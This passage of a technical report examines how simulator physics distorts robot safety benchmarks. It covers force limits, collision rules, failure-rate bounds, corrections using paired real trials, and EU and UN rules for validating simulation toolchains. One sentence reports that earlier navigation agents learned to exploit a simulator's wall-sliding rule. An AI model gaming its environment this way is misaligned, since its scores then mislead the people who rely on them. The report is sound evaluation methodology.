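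The impulse, force multiplied by time, is 1 newton-second in both cases. A limit on impulse or on speed at contact would therefore depend much less on the engine. But it couldn't fully replace a force limit, because injury and breakage also depend on how briefly the force acts and how small an area it acts on.

Recording the force can add another error. A program that reads it only once every 50 ms would miss a 4 ms impact about eleven times in twelve.

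### Unsafe successes in manipulation

LIBERO-Safety has 75 tasks, of which 60 require the robot to move. The robot has to grasp objects by a safe part, work beside a simulated person, avoid obstacles on a table, or avoid a human hand that is holding something. Cui, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight vision-language-action models on demonstrations without collisions. The best overall, π0.5, succeeded in 35 to 89 percent of episodes, depending on the task's type and difficulty.

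Any safety violation ends the episode and counts as a failure. No successful episode can therefore include a violation, so the benchmark can't measure how often a policy completes a task unsafely. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of episodes and collided in 10.0 percent, so most of its failures were not collisions.

π0.5's collision rate on these tasks was 12.7 percent with 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0 percent with 500, from which Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more training data makes it safer. If each rate covers 150 episodes, as the protocol suggests, the difference is four collisions, well within sampling error.

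The benchmark uses the physics engine for two kinds of safety check. One searches the engine's list of contacts for forbidden pairs of bodies, so it counts a light touch the same as a violent impact and would also count a false contact. The other compares the normal force on each finger with a limit, so it is sensitive to contact stiffness. Cui, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

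SafeVLA-Bench measures unsafe successes. Fan and colleagues ran 24 policies on the existing tasks of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a newer version of RoboCasa, without changing the success checks. They then searched the recordings of 22,500 episodes for eight kinds of violation. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, among those where the check for that violation applies.

| Check | Limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
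|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force at any recorded contact | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | not available | 35.6% |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | not available | 1.0% |
| Neighbouring object moved | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Held object tilted | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Held object slipped | 2 cm | 0% | not available |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
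| Arm touched itself | any contact | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of LIBERO episodes, but each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its episodes. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke at least one rule in 38 to 56 percent of its successful episodes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9 percent, but ranked sixth of nine on safety.

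These rates depend strongly on the force limit.

| Force limit | Unsafe share of LIBERO successes | Unsafe share of RoboCasa-365 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

The first row also shows how an error in the engine could affect the results. If a stiffer contact setting doubled every force but left the motion unchanged, the result at 200 newtons would match the present result at 100. In the 2 kg part example, the force changed by a factor of five.

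Most force violations were also very brief, typically lasting a single 50 ms control step on LIBERO. When Fan and colleagues counted only violations lasting at least two consecutive steps, the number fell by 64 percent on LIBERO and 30 percent on RoboCasa-365. They say that the recorded peaks are partly artifacts of MuJoCo, which smooths brief impacts because it computes contact only once per time step. Zhou and colleagues criticize the benchmark for taking the simulated physics as correct. This criticism describes the scores fairly, although Fan and colleagues do discuss the problem.

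In one LIBERO starting state, the force exceeded 200 newtons in the first recorded frame, and this alone produced a violation in 12 episodes. The cause could be an object that starts inside its support, since Zhou and colleagues found such overlaps in about a third of LIBERO's starting states.

The basis for the 200-newton limit is also questionable. The limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for contact between robots and people, but the simulated scenes contain no people. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy included a violation. Fan and colleagues suggest that the task itself may be responsible, but overly stiff contact could produce the same pattern.

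The zero for slipping objects is also suspicious. In a pilot with a real low-cost arm, the object slid in the fingers or fell early in 6 of 28 lifts. The arm, the policy and the criterion all differed, so this is not a direct test of the simulator. The published formula may explain the zero even if the physics is correct. It appears to count a slip only when a held object sinks 2 cm below the surface it was lifted from, so an object that slid out of the gripper and back onto the table would never count.

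### Sliding along an obstacle or stopping

In indoor navigation, a single simulator rule can change both safety and success scores. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings in Habitat. Each agent attempted the same 1,839 routes, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent stopped within 3 metres of the goal.

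In this setup, Habitat treats the agent as a cylinder and uses a map of the floor area where the cylinder fits. If a forward step would leave this area, the simulator shortens the step and records a collision. It does not compute contact forces, so the record contains no information about force or damage. The scenes have no moving people.

The simulator can then handle the step in two ways. Under the usual rule, the agent slides along the edge of the obstacle, a behaviour that agents in earlier navigation work had learned to exploit. Under the stricter rule, the agent stays at or near the point where it began the step. Pham and colleagues ran every agent under both rules. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for sliding and the second is for stopping.

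| Agent | Success | Successes that include a collision | Actions that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% / 31.4% | 56.8% / 48.4% | 4.9% / 30.5% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% / 50.5% | 41.7% / 42.3% | 4.0% / 13.9% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% / 41.5% | 40.2% / 31.8% | 4.9% / 21.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% / 27.7% | 38.5% / 17.6% | 6.8% / 41.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% / 12.1% | 40.9% / 23.3% | 8.0% / 62.4% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% / 10.4% | 41.5% / 20.9% | 6.1% / 53.3% |

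The stopping rule makes the agents look more dangerous by one measure and less dangerous by another. They collide far more often because they keep pushing against the same obstacle. But for five of the six agents, a smaller share of successful episodes includes a collision, because many episodes with collisions now fail and are no longer counted in that share. The rule also changes the ranking by success, moving OmniNav from first to third.

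The measured collision rate also depends on the definition of a collision. Some programs infer a collision when a forward command moves the agent less than 0.1 mm. A sliding agent keeps moving, so this method missed the contact in 78 to 88 percent of the episodes that had one. For ETP-R1, it would lower the reported share of successes with a collision from 41.7 to 6.4 percent.

Pham and colleagues also built a guard that blocks forward steps likely to cause a collision and turns the agent away. With the stopping rule, the guard raised success rates by 7 to 29 points. With sliding, success rates changed by less than a point, although more of the successes were free of collisions. The guard's benefit therefore depends on how the simulator handles contact with a wall. Pham and colleagues regard stopping as the more cautious choice for agents meant for real robots, but they did not test a physical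 robot, which might also scrape along a wall or tip over. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results on these tasks, only three state which rule they used.

### What zero failures can prove

For serious accidents, an assessor needs to know whether the failure rate is low enough, and a test may produce no failures at all. If failures occur independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5 percent gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

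$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent. A robot that fails at that rate and performs 100 tasks a day would fail once every ten days on average. Lowering the bound to 0.001 percent takes 300,000 episodes without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 episodes raises the bound from about 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent.

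Small tests prove little about rare events. LIBERO-Safety runs ten episodes per task for each trained policy. If a policy has no collisions in those ten episodes, its true collision rate on that task could still be 26 percent.

The episodes must also be independent draws from the situations of interest. If the policy and the engine are both deterministic, running 50 starting states 60 times each gives 3,000 episodes but at most 50 different results.

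Even a correct bound applies only to failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose a real cup breaks in one of every 100 attempts, but the simulated cup is unbreakable. After a million simulated episodes without a breakage, the formula gives a bound of 0.0003 percent, more than 3,000 times below the real rate. The slip check in SafeVLA-Bench may have a similar problem. It applied to at least 7,200 LIBERO episodes and never reported a violation. If those episodes are treated as independent, the bound is about 0.04 percent, but if the check can't register an ordinary slip, the bound doesn't measure how securely the robot holds objects.

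Engine errors can also create failures. If an engine wrongly throws an object off the table in one of every 200 episodes, even a perfect policy will appear to fail 0.5 percent of the time. A developer could not then demonstrate a failure rate of 0.1 percent, no matter how many episodes they ran.

### Uses that tolerate error and uses that don't

Simulation is most valuable for tests that would be unethical or too destructive on a real robot, such as staging hundreds of collisions with people. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot moved near a person. It used the clips to test whether vision-language models could recognize a collision or warn of one, in some cases less than 0.2 seconds before it happened.

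GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored highest of the three models, with an average F1 score of only 56 percent. The labels came from the simulator's contact flags, so the test depends on the engine being right about whether and when bodies touch, but not about how hard. The simulator can also detect contact too light to see in the camera images.

A simulator also provides measurements that are difficult to make in reality. The real arm in Fan and colleagues' pilot had no suitable force sensors, so they could not score contact force. Even a well-equipped robot can't directly measure the force between two objects that it isn't touching.

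A simulator can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful for finding hazards, because a false alarm only takes an engineer some time to check. However, a search that finds no hazards is much weaker evidence than a confirmed hazard, because the simulator's errors may have hidden one, and a second simulator with the same errors would not reveal it either.

Comparisons between policies can also be valid with inaccurate physics if the errors affect the policies about equally. Safety measures don't always meet this condition. Fan and colleagues conclude that their rankings are robust to moderate changes to the limits, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But a third of the comparisons behind that average could not change, because the altered limit affected none of the scores. When they raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the safest policy changed in all five groups of tasks, counting new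 ties as changes. In the MANIGUARD trials, simulated and real violation rates were almost uncorrelated, even though the success rates agreed well.

Safety comparisons are more trustworthy when they use measures that depend less on contact stiffness. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train π0.5 further on one LIBERO suite, which raised its share of safe episodes from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average. In their main tests on that suite, π0.5 moved a neighbouring object too far in 23.5 percent of episodes but exceeded the force limit in only 1.0 percent. So most of the improvement probably came from disturbing fewer objects, which is more likely to carry over to a real robot than a lower simulated peak force.

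Certifying a failure rate is much harder, because the rate itself has to be right. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists common simulator assumptions that could make a robot look safer than it is, including calibrated sensors, fixed delays and simplified contact. It also notes that a simulator resets the scene after every episode. If an evaluation counts the reset as a recovery, it leaves out lasting damage and the cost of repair. To claim that a robot harms someone less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would have to show that none of these assumptions hides failures at that rate. More simulated episodes can't show this, so the claim also needs evidence from real trials.

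## Correcting simulated failure rates with real trials

A developer who needs an accurate failure rate can't get it from simulation alone, and real trials are slow. One compromise is to run a large simulated evaluation and repeat a small random part of it on the robot. Each repeated scene gives a simulated result and a real one, and the average difference between them is an estimate of the simulator's error. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They developed it for problems in which people use a few careful measurements to correct many quick predictions, for example by checking some of the galaxies that a computer vision model has classified.

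### The corrected estimate

Let $f$ be the simulated result of an episode and $Y$ the real result in the matching scene, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With $N$ simulated episodes and $n$ further pairs, the estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{mean difference on the pairs}}$$

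Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 percent of 2,000 simulated episodes. In 50 pairs of real and simulated trials, it succeeds in 60 percent of the real trials and 78 percent of the simulated ones. The estimated real success rate is 80 + (60 − 78) = 62 percent, so the estimated failure rate is 38 percent instead of the simulated 20 percent.

The same sum can be written as 60 + (80 − 78). The real trials alone give 60 percent, and the simulation adds only 2 points, because the 50 scenes were slightly harder in simulation than the other 2,000. The simulator's average error cancels out, but its results still help show whether the scenes in the real trials were typical.

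How much this information helps depends on the variance of the estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated results and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences. If a share $a$ of the pairs succeeds only in simulation and a share $b$ only in reality, then $\sigma_{Y-f}^2 = a + b - (a-b)^2$. The example doesn't determine $a$ and $b$, since several combinations produce 78 and 60 percent.

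| Pairs that succeed only in simulation | Pairs that succeed only in reality | Standard error | Real trials alone with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5.5 points | 79 |
| 11 | 2 | 6.8 points | 52 |
| 15 | 6 | 8.8 points | 31 |

The estimate is 62 percent in every row. The 50 real trials alone give it a standard error of 6.9 points. In the first row, adding the simulation reduces that error as much as 29 more real trials would. In the second, it reduces the error only as much as about two more trials would, and in the third it makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone.

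Running more simulated episodes hardly changes this. With 2,000 episodes, the first term of the variance is already tiny, and an unlimited number would lower the standard error in the second row only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. For large $N$, the correction gives a lower standard error than real trials alone only if the differences vary less than the real results do. When simulated and real results have equal variance, that requires a correlation above 0.5 across individual scenes. Studies of ranking usually report a correlation across policies, which does not show whether this condition is met.

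An evaluator can also give the simulation less weight by multiplying every simulated result by a factor between 0 and 1. In the second row, the best factor is about 0.52, which lowers the standard error to 6.2 points. But the evaluator has to estimate that factor from the same few pairs, so the interval can be too narrow.

### When the interval is valid

The paired scenes and the simulated ones must both be random draws from the set of conditions the evaluator cares about. If a technician chooses the paired scenes that are easiest to set up on the robot, the correction applies only to easy scenes.

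Developers also have to finalize the simulator, and the rule that turns a real scene into a simulated one, before they look at the pairs. If they adjust friction until the 50 pairs agree, the differences will look smaller than in new scenes. They can use some real trials for tuning, but they then need different ones for the correction.

The interval is valid even if the simulator is wrong, whether in its contact physics or in any other way. The simulator can even run a fine-tuned version of the policy, as PolaRiS does, provided that the robot runs the original. A poor simulator only makes the interval wider.

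With few trials, the usual interval of about two standard errors either way is only approximate. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, instead uses an interval that is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits. For each candidate value of the mean, the method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the true mean is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten dollars. The method rejects every candidate for which the gambler reaches ten dollars, and the remaining candidates form a 90 percent interval.

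SureSim has two versions. The two-stage version computes one interval for the simulated mean and another for the mean difference, then adds them. The other version puts all the episodes into a single calculation and needs fewer simulated episodes to produce an interval of the same width. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the two-stage version to fine-grained manipulation.

### SureSim on a real robot arm

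The SureSim tests, published in October 2025, used a Franka arm, about 120 physical objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a matching setup in the simulator ManiSkill3. Software generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The additional simulated episodes used more than 2,100 other objects from RoboCasa's library.

They tested two policies. The first, a diffusion policy, generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second, π0, was fine-tuned to put seven different objects in a box, with 40 demonstrations for each object. Both policies could get partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp.

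A single simulated episode is a noisy prediction of a single real one, because a small shift in the object's position can change the outcome. So the researchers ran 20 simulated episodes for each real starting position, with the object shifted within a 2 cm square, and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and on the robot. Both steps can make the paired simulated and real results agree better without more real trials.

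Each evaluation used 60 pairs, with up to 700 additional simulations for the diffusion policy and about 2,100 for π0. The researchers repeated each evaluation 100 times with different random selections from the real trials they had collected.

| Policy | Correlation between paired scores | Mean real score | Mean simulated score on the same scenes | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
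|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 24.6% | 18.8% | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 98.3% | 93.2% | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the average width of the interval fell from 18.7 to 16 points. Since width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of objects tested, real trials alone would need about 82 objects instead of 60 to achieve the same width. The robot made five attempts per object, so the 60 pairs took 300 real attempts. The saving is useful but smaller than the ordinary variance formula suggests. With unlimited simulation, that formula would make the 60 pairs as informative as about 116 real results. Most of the difference is presumably because the interval has to be wider to be valid for small samples.

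In the last row, simulation did not help at all. The simulated mean was only 5 points from the real one, about as close as for the diffusion policy, but the simulated scores did not predict which scenes would go wrong on the robot. The fourth starting position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, and the correlation disappeared without it. π0 also succeeded so often in the other three positions that its real scores hardly varied. This is a problem for safety work because developers most want to certify policies that almost never fail.

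The experiment also doesn't fully meet one of the conditions for a valid interval, that the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution as the physical ones. The researchers treat their 120 physical objects as the distribution they want to evaluate, but they took the additional simulated objects from a different library, after removing objects unlike the physical ones. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 82.0 percent on simulated copies of the physical objects and 77.2 percent on the library objects. The correction doesn't remove this difference, so the final estimate averages about 78 percent, while the real trials averaged 82.5 percent. The interval's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error. The researchers acknowledge that no sufficiently large collection of physical objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

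The researchers checked the guarantee without a robot by treating one lighting setup in the simulator as reality and another as the simulation. The paired scores correlated at 0.97, and SureSim gave narrower intervals than the "real" trials alone at every confidence level they tried. They also tested a rival method that uses the data to choose how much weight to give the simulation. Its intervals seemed to miss the true mean more often as the researchers added simulated episodes, which is the risk of estimating the weight.

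### Conditions and harms that the pairs leave out

The correction applies only to the mix of conditions in the real trials. Suppose all 50 pairs involve dry objects and the simulator overestimates success on them by 18 points. The error for wet objects could be 5 points or 50, so subtracting 18 from their simulated score would be a guess. The correction is also specific to one policy. In YUBI-Real2Sim, the simulator's error differed widely between two policies on the same task, so each needed its own real trials. A new version of the policy or the engine also requires new pairs.

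Rare harms are harder to estimate. Suppose a robot injures someone in 2 of 2,000 simulated episodes, but no one is injured in the 50 paired trials, real or simulated. Every difference is then zero, so the estimate is 0.1 percent, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. That understates the uncertainty, because 50 real trials without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below 6 percent. The strict interval avoids this false precision because it is very wide.

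It might help to run more real trials where simulation and reality differ most, as SureSim proposes. The evaluator would then have to weight each trial to account for how likely it was to be chosen, or the estimate would be biased. But evaluators can't direct trials toward a kind of harm that the simulator never produces and that nobody has thought of.

### What vehicle regulators require of a virtual test

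Car manufacturers face the same problem when they use simulation to get a vehicle approved. If a manufacturer submits a mathematical model, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires it to run a physical test and compare the test's results with the model's. For automated driving, regulators now ask for much more.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It sets out how a manufacturer must show that a "virtual toolchain" (the simulation models and software together) is credible enough to support a safety claim. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, and did not change the simulation requirements.

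The table lists the main steps. Its last column suggests an equivalent for robot manipulation, which the regulation does not cover.

| Step | What the manufacturer has to document | Possible equivalent for a robot simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Each release of the toolchain, and which release produced which results | The exact engine version, since PhysX 5.3.1 and 5.4.0 can report different contacts |
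| Data | The origin and quality of the data behind the model, and how the team fitted parameters to it | The recordings from which the team fitted friction and motor settings |
| Scope and limits | Assumptions, known limitations, and why the tolerated gap between simulated and real results is acceptable | A statement that simulated cups cannot break |
| Code verification | Tests for numerical and logical faults, including a search for inputs that cause unrealistic behaviour | A search for starting states in which objects fly out of containers |
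| Calculation verification | Estimates of numerical error | Reruns with shorter time steps and more solver iterations |
| Sensitivity analysis | The parameters that affect the results most | Reruns with other values for friction, mass and contact stiffness |
| Validation | A comparison with real measurements, using chosen metrics and scenarios | Paired real and simulated trials |
| Uncertainty | The combined effect of uncertain inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions | Reruns in an engine with a different contact model |

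The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate and use the simulation are competent. If a model includes randomness, the manufacturer must state its variance and be able to repeat a run exactly, which would rule out some of the flaky driving simulators described earlier. How much scrutiny a tool needs depends on the possible harm to people and on how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.

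All this goes into a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which can audit the documents and run its own physical tests. If the results remain uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Putting a robot benchmark through these steps would probably have exposed RoboTwin's false contacts, because the verification step involves looking for that sort of behaviour.

The regulation doesn't set a required accuracy for simulations. The manufacturer proposes the metrics, scenarios and tolerance, and justifies them to the authority. The regulation also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. No set of paired trials can prove this, but a manufacturer can make it plausible with a good physical model and a wide choice of scenarios.

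### The UN rules and their status

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, includes similar principles for judging virtual toolchains. It applies to driver-assistance systems, which leave the human driver responsible for the car.

More recently, in June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must make sure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria". One of the rules' two legal forms is a global technical regulation, which has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each participating country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, or to explain why it can't, according to the US agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

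The other is UN Regulation No. 185, part of an older agreement under which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. Until then, the EU regulation is the only one of the two in force for fully automated vehicles.

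*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarizes a draft global regulation that combines simulation, track tests and real driving but sets no explicit performance figures. Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that manufacturers would have to document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical error, and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no level of fidelity for simulations but expects higher quality where the risk is greater. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit from such a requirement, though the article's account closely resembles the EU text.

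The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to its section on simulation. It called the requirements "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also said they give no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has tested enough.

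The complaint about staff is weak, since somebody who doesn't know a simulator's limits can easily misread its results. The complaint about the missing benchmark is stronger and also applies to the EU regulation. London suggests that regulators avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes toolchains hard to compare. The robot evidence supports this, since changing PhysX's settings alone stopped the can from flying out of RoboTwin's basket. The industry group ASAM is developing standard measures of simulation quality.

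### General-purpose robots

The EU regulation covers road vehicles that carry passengers or goods, so it does not require developers of household robots or warehouse humanoids to produce a simulation handbook. They could still adopt the same steps, most of which don't need a real robot. Recording the engine version, shortening the time step and repeating a run in a second engine take only computing time and some engineering.

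Validation would be harder for a general-purpose robot than for an automated car. The car has a defined operating area, such as a fixed route or a car park, whereas the robot may handle thousands of kinds of objects, each with its own friction, stiffness and way of breaking. SureSim needed 60 pairs for an interval about 16 points wide on one simple task, so a developer would have to choose which tasks justify real trials.

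The EU vehicle regulation also provides for rare harms that tests before approval can miss. A manufacturer must report safety-critical events to the authorities without delay and show every year that its vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. For robots, such records could eventually cover far more real episodes than any laboratory could run, including conditions that nobody thought to simulate. They would arrive only after the robots were working among people, so they could correct an estimated failure rate that was too low but couldn't prevent the first injuries.
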